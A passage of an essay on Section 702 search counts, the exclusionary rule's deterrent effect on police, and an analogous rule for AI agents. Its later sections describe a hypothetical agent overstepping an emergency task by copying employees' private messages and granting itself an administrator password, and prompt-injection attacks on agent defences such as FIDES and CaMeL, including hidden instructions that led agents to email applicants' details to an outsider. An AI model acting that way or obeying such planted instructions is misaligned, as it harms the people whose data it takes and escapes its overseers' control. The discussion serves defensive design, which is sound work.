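|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | |
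| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

These figures depend on how the FBI counts. Its year runs from December to November. According to ODNI, the FBI began removing duplicates with the figures for 2022, so ten searches for the same email address count as one. It had originally reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021, so the lower figure for that year appears to be a recount with duplicates removed. The FBI also overcounts some batch searches, because if one search in a batch of 50 concerns an American, all 50 count.

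The 2021 figure was also unusually high. The government attributed about 1.9 million of that year's searches to batches looking for potential victims of foreign hackers. Without those searches, the fall in 2022 was still large, but closer to 90% than to 96%.

The Justice Department and the FBI's internal auditors now review every search for an American. *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports 98.9% compliance with the rules. If that rate applies to all 7,413 searches in 2025, about 80 broke the rules. Staff involved in a violation immediately lose access to the raw data while the FBI investigates.

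But the FBI made other changes over the same years. It altered its software so that staff had to choose to include this data in a search, and it required a lawyer to approve large batches of searches. In 2024 Congress extended that requirement to batches of any size and banned most searches that look only for evidence of a crime. Staff must also write a justification before searching for an American. ODNI attributes the recent low numbers largely to technical and policy controls and to caution among staff, and nobody can separate the effect of the audits from these other causes.

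The fall in searches may even have done more to make the audits workable than the audits did to reduce searches. The FBI made about 8,100 of these searches a day in 2021, too many for any team of lawyers to read, and about 20 a day in 2025. A company whose agents declare thousands of emergencies may likewise have to reduce that number, by changing permissions and defaults, before anyone can review them all.

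A drop in searches also doesn't prove that the remaining ones are better. The Record reports that about 38% of searches returned information in 2024 and 28% in 2025, although removing duplicates makes both figures approximate. An empty result can be useful, for example to rule somebody out. Nobody counts the useful searches that a cautious analyst decided not to make.

An emergency exception doesn't always become routine. FBI staff can run a batch search without a lawyer's approval if the circumstances are urgent enough. ODNI reports that they ran 3,486 approved batch searches in the year to November 2025 and never used the exception, whereas Norwegian hospital staff used theirs constantly. The lawyers may have answered fast enough that nobody needed the exception, or staff may have been afraid to use it.

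Section 702 is also an example of a deadline that passed without stopping the collection it authorised. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress hadn't renewed it. But the surveillance court approves the collection for a year at a time, and the law lets it continue until the current approval runs out, so agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027, as Sledge (2026) notes in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Supporters want to renew the law through the annual defence bill, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. In early December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) still described the law as lapsed.

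Congress wrote those extra nine months into the law. A company could create the same gap by accident if it gives an agent emergency permission until 8 a.m. but an access key that works for a year. To avoid this, the key has to expire when the permission does.

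## Whether excluding tainted evidence deters police

In ordinary police work, the exclusionary rule generally bars prosecutors from proving guilt at trial with evidence from an unlawful search, much as FISA bans using the results of rejected emergency surveillance. The rule has covered federal prosecutions since 1914 and state ones since 1961, and researchers have tried for more than fifty years to find out whether it makes police obey the law.

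### What courts exclude

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches but doesn't specify what should happen after one. In Weeks v. United States (1914), officers entered Fremont Weeks's home in Kansas City without a warrant and took letters that helped convict him of sending lottery tickets through the mail. The Supreme Court ruled that the trial court should have returned his letters. That decision didn't bind state courts, and about half the states still admitted illegally seized evidence in 1961.

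Mapp v. Ohio (1961) extended the exclusionary rule to every state. Cleveland police looking for a bombing suspect had forced their way into Dollree Mapp's home, never produced a valid warrant, and charged her over obscene books they found.

Police can also use one unlawful act to find other evidence, and that evidence is tainted if they obtained it by exploiting the act, even indirectly. In Wong Sun v. United States (1963), federal agents broke into James Wah Toy's home. Toy told them about a man who had heroin, and that man handed it over. The Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using the statement or the heroin against Toy because the agents had obtained both by exploiting the break-in. But it allowed them to use a confession by Wong Sun, whom agents had also arrested unlawfully. A court had released him and he had returned voluntarily days later to talk, so the link to the arrest had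 become too weak to taint the confession.

### When courts admit it anyway

In Nix v. Williams (1984), Iowa police had violated a murder suspect's right to a lawyer by persuading him to lead them to a child's body. About 200 volunteers were already searching nearby. The court admitted the evidence because the search party would have found the body anyway. It reasoned that exclusion should leave police no worse off than if they had obeyed the law.

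In Murray v. United States (1988), agents entered a Boston warehouse without a warrant and saw bales of marijuana. They left, obtained a warrant without mentioning the first visit, and came back for the bales. The court held that prosecutors could use the marijuana if the warrant was independent of the first visit, meaning that the agents had intended to seek it anyway and nothing they saw on that visit could have influenced the judge who issued it.

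Courts also admit evidence from many honest police mistakes. *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception* (Tokson and Gentithes, 2025) traces this to United States v. Leon (1984), in which police had relied on a warrant that a judge shouldn't have issued. In Herring v. United States (2009), an officer arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn months earlier without updating its database. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence from that arrest. It reserved exclusion for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct and, in some circumstances, recurring negligence.

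The rule also has little force before trial. Grand juries, which decide whether to charge someone, can consider tainted evidence. As Pizzi (2013) notes, the court thought that excluding it there would add little deterrence.

### Two reasons for the rule

The Supreme Court now justifies exclusion almost entirely as a deterrent. If police search unlawfully to win convictions, they should stop once courts exclude the evidence. On this theory, exclusion is worthwhile only when it prevents enough misconduct to justify letting some guilty people go free. The exceptions follow from this theory, since the threat of exclusion can't deter an officer who thinks he is obeying the law.

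An older theory is that courts shouldn't benefit from unlawful acts. A judge who convicts someone with stolen letters uses the theft, even if excluding the letters would never change any officer's behaviour. This theory leaves much less room for the exception in Leon, because the search was just as unlawful whatever the officer believed.

In 1926 Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, stated the main objection to excluding tainted evidence: the criminal goes free "because the constable has blundered." Defenders reply that police who obeyed the Fourth Amendment would never have had the evidence, so the amendment itself prevents the conviction, not the exclusionary rule. This reply holds when police had no grounds for a search. But if they could have got a warrant and didn't bother, the conviction was lost because the evidence was excluded, since obeying the law would have produced it.

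### What exclusion can deter

Suppose an unjustified search would give an officer evidence worth g, and the chance that a court catches the violation is p. If it does, he loses the evidence but nothing else. His expected payoff is

(1 − p)g

which is positive whenever p is below 1. Even if courts catch 90% of violations, a search worth 10 still has an expected payoff of 1, compared with nothing for leaving the suspect alone. A thief would face the same odds if his only punishment were to return what he stole.

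This assumes that searching takes the officer no effort. If it takes effort worth 2, the search stops being worthwhile once p exceeds 80%. Exclusion can therefore deter searches that were already barely worth making.

Excluding evidence deters unlawful searches better when the officer has a lawful way to get the same evidence. Suppose the evidence is worth 10 to him, or 7 after the time he spends on paperwork for a warrant. If p is the chance that a court excludes evidence from an unlawful search, that search is worth 10(1 − p), so he should get the warrant if p is above 30%. Exclusion can therefore lead police to get warrants that judges would have granted. It does much less to stop searches for which they had no grounds, because their only alternative is to go without the evidence.

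A further penalty, F, for officers who get caught changes the calculation. The search then pays (1 − p)g − pF, which is negative when

p > g/(g + F)

With g = 10 and F = 40, the threshold is 20%. The penalty has to grow quickly as detection gets worse. If courts catch only 2% of unlawful searches, F must exceed 490 to deter a search worth 10.

The exceptions in Nix and Murray weaken the incentive to get a warrant. If a court admits evidence because police would have found it lawfully anyway, an officer who skipped the warrant keeps the full benefit of 10, while a colleague who got one receives 7. Many courts therefore reject a bare claim that police could have obtained a warrant.

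Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in Murray, objected that agents could now look first and apply for a warrant only if they found something. Suppose one warehouse in five contains drugs and each application takes three hours. For five warehouses, agents who apply before every search spend 15 hours on applications, while agents who look first spend only three. The court answered that agents must show they would have applied anyway, but it is difficult for anyone else to check this.

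### Behaviour before and after Mapp

Mapp let researchers compare policing before and after the rule took effect. In 1970 the law professor Dallin Oaks published the first large collection of evidence. He found no clear change in drug and weapons arrests or convictions in Cincinnati after 1961. Gambling arrests fell sharply, but police had been making fewer gambling raids since 1959.

Canon (1974), in *Is the Exclusionary Rule in Failing Health?*, objected that one city was too small a sample and collected arrest figures from 14 cities that had adopted the rule because of Mapp. Three of them show how much the results varied:

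| Arrests in 1960 and 1962 | Cincinnati | Baltimore | Buffalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen property | 235, then 313 | 488, then 274 | 72, then 57 |
| Weapons | 237, then 189 | 1,559, then 1,031 | 125, then 97 |
| Narcotics | 70, then 72 | 502, then 275 | 112, then 69 |
| Gambling | 858, then 369 | 623, then 467 | 171, then 222 |

Baltimore's police made far fewer arrests for all four offences, which is hard to explain without Mapp. But Canon chose Baltimore as an extreme case to counter Oaks's use of Cincinnati. Four other cities responded about as little as Cincinnati. Arrest counts are also a poor measure of unlawful searches. They can fall because a police chief loses interest in gambling, and an officer who switches to lawful searches may arrest just as many people.

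Search warrants are a more direct measure, because an officer who applies for one is at least trying to follow the procedure. Canon reproduces counts by the political scientist Michael Ban, who found that Boston's police obtained 267 warrants in 1960 and 940 in 1963. Cincinnati's count rose from 7 to 100. Boston's total fell to 560 by 1965, still about twice the 1960 figure.

Canon also sent questionnaires to police departments and prosecutors in large cities. Of the 74 cities that compared their use of warrants in 1973 with five or six years earlier, 59 reported an increase of at least 50%. On average, respondents attributed 55% of the increase to drug crime and 24% to court rulings. Canon argues that police searched more because of drug crime, but got warrants first because of the exclusionary rule.

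One ruling had a clearer effect. In Chimel v. California (1969), the Supreme Court held that police arresting someone at home could search only the area within that person's reach. The share of departments whose policy set that limit rose from 28% in 1967–68 to 85% in 1973. The departments reported their own policies, fewer than half of those Canon contacted replied, and a written policy doesn't prove that officers follow it. Still, the change suggests that departments cared about losing evidence.

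Warrants can be a weak protection if judges review them as quickly as Utah's do, so some of the searches that police began getting warrants for may have been no better justified than before.

*Search and Seizure* (Spiotto, 1973) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from Chicago's courts. Defendants in drug and gun cases asked judges to exclude evidence more and more often between 1950 and 1970, and Spiotto argued that requests should have become rarer if the rule worked. But Illinois had adopted the rule long before 1950, so the study didn't compare police with and without it. More requests could also mean that more defendants had competent lawyers. Oaks's figures for the same city show the opposite trend in gambling cases, where the share of defendants who got evidence thrown out fell from 76% in 1950 to 45% in 1969.

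### Fewer searches or better stories

Law students at Columbia University examined every misdemeanour drug arrest in New York City in the six months before and the six months after Mapp. Narcotics Bureau officers made 1,468 of these arrests in the first period and 726 in the second. The share in which they reported finding drugs hidden on the suspect, which usually means that they had searched the person, fell from 35% to 3%. The share in which the suspect had supposedly dropped the drugs or was holding them in plain sight rose from 30% to 74%.

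Suspects probably didn't start dropping drugs that much more often within a year. An officer who sees drugs on the pavement doesn't need to justify a search, and several New York lawyers and judges concluded that police were lying about seeing suspects drop them.

However, the percentages exaggerate the change because total arrests had halved. Arrests with hidden drugs fell from about 510 to about 20, while arrests with dropped or visible drugs rose from about 440 to about 540. If officers had made all the same searches and lied about how they found the drugs, the second group would have grown by nearly 500 instead of about 100. Unless genuine cases of dropped drugs also fell sharply, officers had stopped making most of the missing arrests rather than reporting them with a false story. The students thought searches had become more strictly controlled, despite an unknown amount of lying.

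### What officers and observers report

For *The Exclusionary Rule and Deterrence*, Orfield (1987) interviewed 26 Chicago narcotics officers, who said that losing evidence in court had taught them search law and led them to use warrants more. They generally found out when a judge had excluded their evidence and understood why. Fourteen years earlier, Spiotto had found that Chicago courts and prosecutors told police very little about questionable searches.

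Deterrence depends on that feedback, so the improvement plausibly explains why a rule that seemed useless in the 1960s might have started to work later. But Orfield's sample was small, and narcotics officers go to court unusually often. Officers whose arrests rarely lead to a contested hearing have fewer chances to learn. People also tend to overstate to interviewers how well they follow the law.

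Observers who accompany police can see searches that never reach a court. In *Suspect Searches*, Gould and Mastrofski (2004) compared observers' records of searches in a medium-sized American city with the constitutional rules. Harcourt reports in *Unconstitutional Police Searches and Collective Responsibility* that 30% of the 115 searches were unconstitutional by the study's conservative estimate. The figure was 46% for stop-and-frisk searches, in which an officer stops someone and pats them down.

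The department was one of the more professional in its state and required more recruit training hours than at least four-fifths of departments nationally. A few otherwise model officers carried out most of the unlawful searches. The vast majority of these searches led to no arrest, charge or citation, so the courts never learned of them.

This counts against exclusion as a deterrent, because p is close to zero for most of these searches. It doesn't prove that the rule has no effect, since nobody observed the same officers without it, and they might have searched unlawfully even more often. The city also had a lot of violent crime and drug trafficking, and Gould and Mastrofski link the misconduct to its war on drugs. A city with less crime might have a lower rate of unlawful searches.

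Some officers break the rules because they don't know them. In Arizona v. Gant (2009), the Supreme Court limited when police may search a car after arresting somebody in it. *Police officers' knowledge of Gant* (2021) reports a survey in which 93% of officers had learned about the decision, most of them within the past year, but 67% wrongly applied the older rule it replaced. Nearly half also failed to recognize searches that the law allowed. The threat of losing evidence can't deter an officer who thinks an illegal search is legal, and the same confusion also prevents legal searches.

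Police groups had also warned that a complicated rule like Gant's would endanger officers. *Police Vehicle Searches and Racial Profiling* examined traffic stops by 13 agencies in seven states and found no evidence that the rule did so.

### Lost cases and crime

Peter Nardulli's *Societal Cost of the Exclusionary Rule* (1983) covers about 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties of Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Prosecutors lost only about 0.6% of them because a judge had excluded evidence, and that figure includes confessions and identifications as well as searches. This is evidence against the assumption, common among critics of the rule, that it frees a lot of criminals. The counties were medium-sized, so the result may not apply to the largest cities.

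Judges don't see the cases that prosecutors drop beforehand. Thomas Davies showed in 1983 that California's prosecutors rejected only 0.8% of felony arrests because of search problems. A federal study in 1982 had suggested that they rejected 4.8% of felony cases for this reason, but that figure was a share of the cases they rejected. After adding losses at later stages, Davies estimated that search problems led to the loss of between 0.6% and 2.35% of felony arrests, and up to 7.1% of drug arrests.

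These figures may be low because police mostly search lawfully, perhaps as a result of the rule, or because judges miss most violations. Gould and Mastrofski's results support the second explanation for street searches, but planned drug raids with warrants could be different.

In *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates*, Atkins and Rubin (2003) tested whether the exclusionary rule increased crime by comparing the 24 states that *Mapp v. Ohio* forced to adopt it in 1961 with the 24 that already had it. They estimated that *Mapp* raised larceny by 3.9%, car theft by 4.4%, burglary by 6.3%, robbery by 7.7% and assault by 18%. Rubin later argued that the Supreme Court had understated the rule's harm, as Dorf on Law's *Exclusion or Damages* (2009) recounts.

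If these estimates are right, they are also evidence that exclusion changes what police do, because losing 1% or 2% of cases couldn't plausibly raise assaults by 18%. In Atkins and Rubin's model, crime rises because police give up searches and turn to methods they consider less effective. The rule's critics therefore can't easily claim both that it increased crime and that police ignored it.

Assault shows the largest effect, though, which is a reason for doubt. Prosecutors seldom need a search to prove an assault, and defendants in assault cases rarely ask judges to exclude evidence. Atkins and Rubin's data don't include drug or gambling offences, where exclusion matters most. Crime was rising across the country in the 1960s, and the states without the rule may have differed in other ways that affected how fast it rose.

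### Searches that never reach a trial

Excluding evidence has no direct effect when police don't want a conviction. In Chicago in 1950, judges threw out the evidence against three-quarters of gambling defendants, but a raid still closed the game and gave the players a night of trouble. Canon recounts that the sociologist Jerome Skolnick saw police in Oakland ignore suspects' rights when a successful prosecution wasn't a major concern.

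Police can also keep using what they learned. If a judge excludes a notebook from one trial, the officers still know the names in it, which may lead them to an informant or a new suspect. American courts have nothing like the British commissioners' power to order the destruction of surveillance material. Suspects usually can't have evidence excluded unless police violated their own rights, so police can search one person unlawfully to build a case against another.

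### Lying about grounds and hiding the source

When an officer and a defendant disagree about what happened, a judge often has only their two accounts to go on. *Mission Impossible* (2022) examined 31 requests to exclude evidence in a northeastern state, all involving such disputes. Most defendants had nothing to support their account, and judges typically believed the police. The sample is small, and the police may have been telling the truth in many of these cases. But an officer who lied would have had a good chance of being believed.

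Orfield later surveyed judges, prosecutors and public defenders in Chicago, who estimated on average that police lied in about 20% of their testimony on searches. These were opinions, not counts, and the defenders' estimates were much higher than the average. Body cameras can now settle some disputes over such testimony if the officer has turned the camera on.

Lying reduces p, and exclusion can encourage lying. An officer who has made an unlawful search loses the evidence if he tells the truth but keeps it if he lies successfully, so the more the evidence matters, the more he gains by lying. Punishing lies as well as unlawful searches helps, but only if somebody can detect the lies.

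An agency can hide a search more thoroughly by rebuilding the case around a second, lawful-looking discovery, a practice called parallel construction. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from wiretaps, informants, intelligence intercepts and a large database of phone records. The unit told agents to leave its role out of their reports and testimony and to recreate the investigation by normal methods. A former federal agent said the unit would tell agents to look for a certain vehicle at a certain truck stop, and they would ask state police to find an excuse to stop it and bring a drug dog.

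Agents can have legitimate reasons to protect an informant, and the original tip may have been lawful. But a defendant who thinks a routine traffic stop led to his arrest won't ask about phone records. Wong Sun requires courts to exclude evidence derived from an unlawful act, and they can't do that if nobody knows the act took place. The FBI's false statements about where it got phone records concealed the source in much the same way.

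Parallel construction differs from what Murray allows because it removes the first step from the file, so a judge can't ask whether the later evidence depended on that step. The court in Murray knew about the first entry and could consider whether the warrant depended on it.

### Good faith and new technology

The exception for honest mistakes gives agencies a reason to try surveillance methods that no court has ruled on. Tokson and Gentithes point to police who relied on older statutes to collect phone location data without a warrant. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that collecting this data generally requires a warrant, but many courts still admitted what police had already collected. So p is effectively zero until the first clear ruling on a method.

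Tokson and Gentithes reviewed more than 5,500 cases, including over 1,100 in which courts considered the substance of a request to exclude evidence. Courts applied the good-faith exception in more than one in eight of these. In nearly 30% of the decisions that applied it, the court never ruled on whether the search was lawful, so police could go on using the same method and claiming good faith.

Supporters of the exception reply that an individual officer can't do better than follow the law as it stands. That is true of the officer, but somebody in the agency chose the method, and the incentive affects whether that person asks for a warrant or waits for legal advice first.

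Geofence warrants, which require a company to identify the phones that were near a crime, show how long courts can take to restrict a police method. Okello Chatrie has been challenging the one that led to his arrest since 2019. In 2022 a federal judge found it invalid but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on it in good faith. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Chatrie in June 2026, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the technique violated the Fourth Amendment (Totenberg and Martin, *Supreme Court restricts use of geofence warrants*, 2026). Techdirt's *SCOTUS Hands Down Limited 4th Amendment Win In Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) considered the victory narrow. Police had little to lose by using the method during those seven years.

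### Damages and discipline

Many critics would replace exclusion with payments to people whom police search unlawfully. Chief Justice Warren Burger proposed in 1971 that a special tribunal award damages against the government, and Rubin wanted police to pay civil damages. Unlike exclusion, damages can compensate an innocent person whose home police ransack without finding anything. They also add the penalty F, which exclusion lacks.

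In practice, officers seldom bear the penalty themselves. American courts dismiss many claims under qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they broke clearly established law. When a claim succeeds, the employer nearly always pays. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in 2014 that officers had personally paid 0.02% of the money plaintiffs won in police civil rights cases in 44 large jurisdictions. A city might still restrain its police to save money, but many victims never sue. If, for example, one unlawful search in 200 led to a $50,000 payment, the city would pay an average of $250 per unlawful search.

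Oaks and Spiotto pointed to Canada, which at the time relied on lawsuits against police instead of an exclusionary rule. Canon went to Vancouver in 1973 to check. Police officials and defence lawyers there agreed that officers sometimes violated people's privacy, but nobody could remember a recent case in which a victim won damages. In 1982 Canada adopted an exclusionary rule, under which judges exclude evidence if admitting it would bring the justice system into disrepute.

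Very large damages could have the opposite problem of deterring proper searches. Most of Orfield's narcotics officers preferred exclusion to lawsuits because they thought the fear of paying would stop them from making searches they ought to make. They had an obvious interest in that answer, but an officer who bears the full cost of a mistaken search and gets little of the benefit from a good one does have reason to be too cautious. *Evaluating the Fourth Amendment Exclusionary Rule*, which examined how well police knew search law and how willing they were to obey it, concluded that exclusion was the least undesirable remedy for lesser violations.

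Discipline is more precise than damages because a police department can suspend the officer who made the search. The department also doesn't have to wait for a trial or a lawsuit. In Hudson v. Michigan (2006), the Supreme Court cited better discipline, along with civil suits, as a reason not to exclude evidence when police enter a home without knocking and waiting. But the people in charge of discipline also want arrests. Oaks looked for a police agency that punished officers for getting evidence excluded and couldn't find one. The unlawful searches that Gould and Mastrofski's observers saw would probably have escaped discipline too, since few left a record that a supervisor might question.

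The strongest practical argument for keeping exclusion alongside other penalties is that it helps detect bad searches. *When Does the Exclusionary Rule Apply?* (2022) notes that courts have narrowed the rule but defendants still have powerful incentives to use it. A defendant who might go free will press his lawyer to question every step of a search, at no cost to the police department. If courts stopped excluding evidence, most defendants would have no reason to challenge searches, and supervisors would hear about fewer bad ones. With exclusion in place, a department could review each successful challenge and discipline officers for serious violations.

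## Discarding what an agent gained without approval

Suppose the reviewer decides that the agent was right to isolate the server, but should not have copied employees' private messages or given itself an administrator's password while it traced the leak. Restoring the server would still leave the agent with the messages and the password. Under an exclusionary rule for agents, it would lose both, along with anything it made from them.

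Nobody appears to have tested such a rule. The results on tracing data below come from published experiments, mostly about hackers or requests for privacy. The list of what to discard, the calculations about deterrence and the proposed exceptions are untested reasoning, based partly on analogy with the police studies.

### What would have to go

| What the agent gained | How the company discards it | What could survive |
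|---|---|---|
| Files, such as the copied messages | Delete the copies | Backups and search indexes |
| Access keys and passwords | Cancel them, and any other keys the agent created with them | Sessions already logged in |
| Task results, such as a report naming a suspect | Withdraw the report and redo the work without the messages | Copies that people have received |
| Entries in the agent's memory | Delete each entry and every later entry based on it | Summaries that mix it with permitted material |
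| Training data made from the episode | Remove it from the dataset | Any model already trained on it |

The company should discard the keys first, because the agent could use them to collect more while the reviewer is still reading. It should clear the messages' contents from the audit log but keep the log itself, which is evidence that the agent broke the rules. The U.S. Code similarly requires the government to keep FISA applications for at least ten years.

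Discarding material is much easier if nobody has used it in the meantime. Under FISA's 72-hour rule for foreigners who turn up in the United States, agencies can't pass on private information about Americans during those hours unless the threat requires it. A company could likewise lock whatever its agent collected until somebody rules on it.

Training data is the hardest to discard, since deleting an example doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The only sure remedy is to restore a version of the model from before that training, which also loses everything else it has learned since. So the company should keep emergency episodes out of training until somebody has reviewed them. It could still use a rejected episode to teach the model what not to do.

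### Labels that travel with data

The company has to find everything that came from the messages before it can delete it. Information-flow tracking software attaches a label to each piece of data and copies the label to anything made from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system for agents. Its labels record whether data came from a trusted source and who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Before the agent uses a tool, a conventional program checks the labels and blocks any action that breaks a rule.

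FIDES is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A company could adapt it by adding a label, such as "emergency 17", for each emergency action. If the reviewer rejected that action, an engineer would find and delete everything with that label.

A language model produces its answer from everything in its context, and nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced it, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Once the agent has read one private message, everything it writes afterwards gets the label, even work unrelated to the messages.

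FIDES limits this by hiding labelled data from the main model, which sees only a placeholder that it can pass to a tool. If the task requires reading the text, a second model without tools reads it, and the software can restrict that model's answer to yes or no. CaMeL, another 2025 system, divides the work similarly. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one model writes a program for the whole task from the user's request alone, a second model handles outside data, and the software that runs the program tracks which values depend on which.

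### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on simulated office tasks. Without label checks, 152 planted attacks worked against an ordinary agent, but none worked with the checks on. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES without checks | FIDES with checks |
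|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

Stronger models lose fewer completed tasks under these systems. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Results also vary a lot between tests. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

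The use of tokens, the units of text a model processes, differs even more. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a CaMeL-style agent added 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent used. A FIDES-style agent added 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history back to the model at every step.

An exclusionary rule needs the labels but not the blocking. Removing the blocking alone would avoid only the smaller part of FIDES's losses, because most of them came from hiding the data, which makes the job harder even when nothing gets blocked. A company could also leave the data visible and let the labels spread. It would then complete more tasks but have to delete more work after a rejection.

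### How far a deletion spreads

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured this spread in agents' long-term memories, which are mostly summaries and facts the model writes for itself. They encrypted each entry with a key calculated from the keys of everything the model had seen when it wrote that entry. Destroying the key to one message therefore makes every entry based on it unreadable, including copies in backups that nobody has located.

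If the model sees f messages while writing an entry, and the company deletes a random share q of all messages, the chance that the entry survives is about

(1 − q)^f

When 1% of messages are deleted, an entry written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one written from 130 messages has a 27% chance. Measured losses were close to this, at 3.8% of entries when the model worked from four messages at a time and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions. The model can rewrite the lost entries from the messages that remain, but that takes extra work.

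An agent that acts in an emergency should keep short, separate notes on the emergency. If it adds the private messages it read to a running summary of the whole night, the company could lose most of the night's work by rejecting that one step.

Ameur and colleagues tested the encryption by giving an attacker every stored file and the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 deleted secrets. When each entry had its own key, the attacker still recovered 67 from entries that the model had derived. With the linked keys, the attacker recovered none.

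### Tracing without labels

A company that didn't label its data can try to use the agent's log to trace how the data influenced it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for this called NeuroTaint, which looks for passages in the agent's output that resemble the source in wording or meaning. If it finds none, it tests whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained neutral text. The court asked a similar question in Murray v. United States, which was whether federal agents would have sought a warrant if they hadn't seen the marijuana.

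Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, 200 of which contained a real flow of information. It missed 13 of those flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms, but the researchers had designed the test around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for. On two sets of an older benchmark, the two systems did about equally well. The audit added only a quarter of a second per unit of work.

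Most misses occurred when the agent had paraphrased the source several times or retrieved it from memory in a later session. Both would be common in an investigation lasting several days.

### Where the trail ends

Ordinary deletion often leaves copies behind. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they live in Paris and later deletes every message that mentions it. The chatbot's other replies still reveal the location. Ohrimenko also removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories, and Copilot referred to it again because it was still in the chat history. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, a memory program for agents, copied the text of each deleted memory into a separate history file.

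Summarizing can erase the record of where a memory came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a deletion can follow only recorded links, and a system that condenses its notes without recording their sources has none. Scoring how strongly each source influenced a memory doesn't fully solve this. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) labels a new memory as untrusted if an untrusted source influenced it strongly enough. In its tests, influence faded with each rewrite, so a cut-off of 0.30 was safe after one step, but after five it had to be 0.10 or lower. A lower cut-off also wrongly labels more entries as untrusted.

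Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' details from a database in which the researchers had hidden an instruction. The second put a summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the details to an outsider. Sending data and instructions separately fixed the problem but lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average.

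*memorywire* (2026) compares seven ways of cleaning an agent's memory after an attacker has corrupted it. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best. But when a harmful instruction sat inside an otherwise useful entry from a trusted source, no automatic method could remove it without losing the useful part, so a person has to sort out such entries.

An agent can also act on information without copying it. If a private message leads it to search one contractor's account before the others, the search contains no text from the message. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES tracks only direct flows of data and misses what a choice of action reveals.

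#### Once a person has read it

Once someone has read a piece of information, a label can't track how they use it. Suppose the engineer reads the agent's report that a contractor is sending out customer records. The company can delete the report, but she'll still check that contractor first, and whatever she finds will look like the result of ordinary work.

American courts faced this problem after Congress made Oliver North, a former White House aide, testify about secret arms sales to Iran. Prosecutors couldn't use his testimony against him, but he gave it over six days on live television. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990) concerns witnesses who had heard him. Prosecutors had known who these witnesses were beforehand, and the trial judge thought that was enough. The appeals court disagreed. It held that a witness who uses barred testimony to refresh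 their memory or organise their account is also using it as evidence. The court set aside North's three convictions and ordered a new hearing, where prosecutors would bear the "heavy burden" of proving that all their evidence came from independent sources. A judge dismissed the case in 1991.

A company can avoid some of this by having a colleague who hasn't read the report redo the investigation. If the engineer has to do it herself, she should first write down what she already knows and which accounts she plans to check.

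### Who is deterred

In the police example, an unlawful search was worth (1 − p)g − pF, where g is the gain, p is the chance that a court catches the search, and F is any further penalty. Whether this formula applies to an agent depends on who loses g.

#### The deployed model

A deployed model loses nothing when the company deletes its output. Its later behavior depends on its training and on what it reads during the task, and deleting old files changes neither unless the agent would have read them again. So even if reviewers caught every violation, the model would behave the same way the next day.

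The company could tell the agent in its instructions that any work based on a rejected action will be thrown away. An agent trying to finish a task might then avoid the shortcut, because taking it would leave the task unfinished. This is plausible for a model trained to plan around such consequences, but nobody seems to have tested it.

#### The model in training

The formula applies more directly to an agent in training than to police officers, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward on average and doesn't depend on fear.

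Suppose a finished task earns 10 points, and an agent that asks first earns 7 on average because sometimes nobody answers. If a shortcut earns nothing when graders catch it, training favours asking once they catch more than 30% of shortcuts, because a shortcut then averages less than 7 points. If graders caught 83%, as Anthropic's classifier did in its test on real overreach, a shortcut would average 1.7 points.

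But some tasks have no permitted solution. Asking then earns 0, so a shortcut worth 1.7 is still better, even with reward withheld when graders catch it. If graders catch 83% of shortcuts, a penalty of just over 2 points would be enough to deter them. If graders caught only 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 90. Developers could also give some reward for stopping and reporting that the task can't be done.

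#### The company

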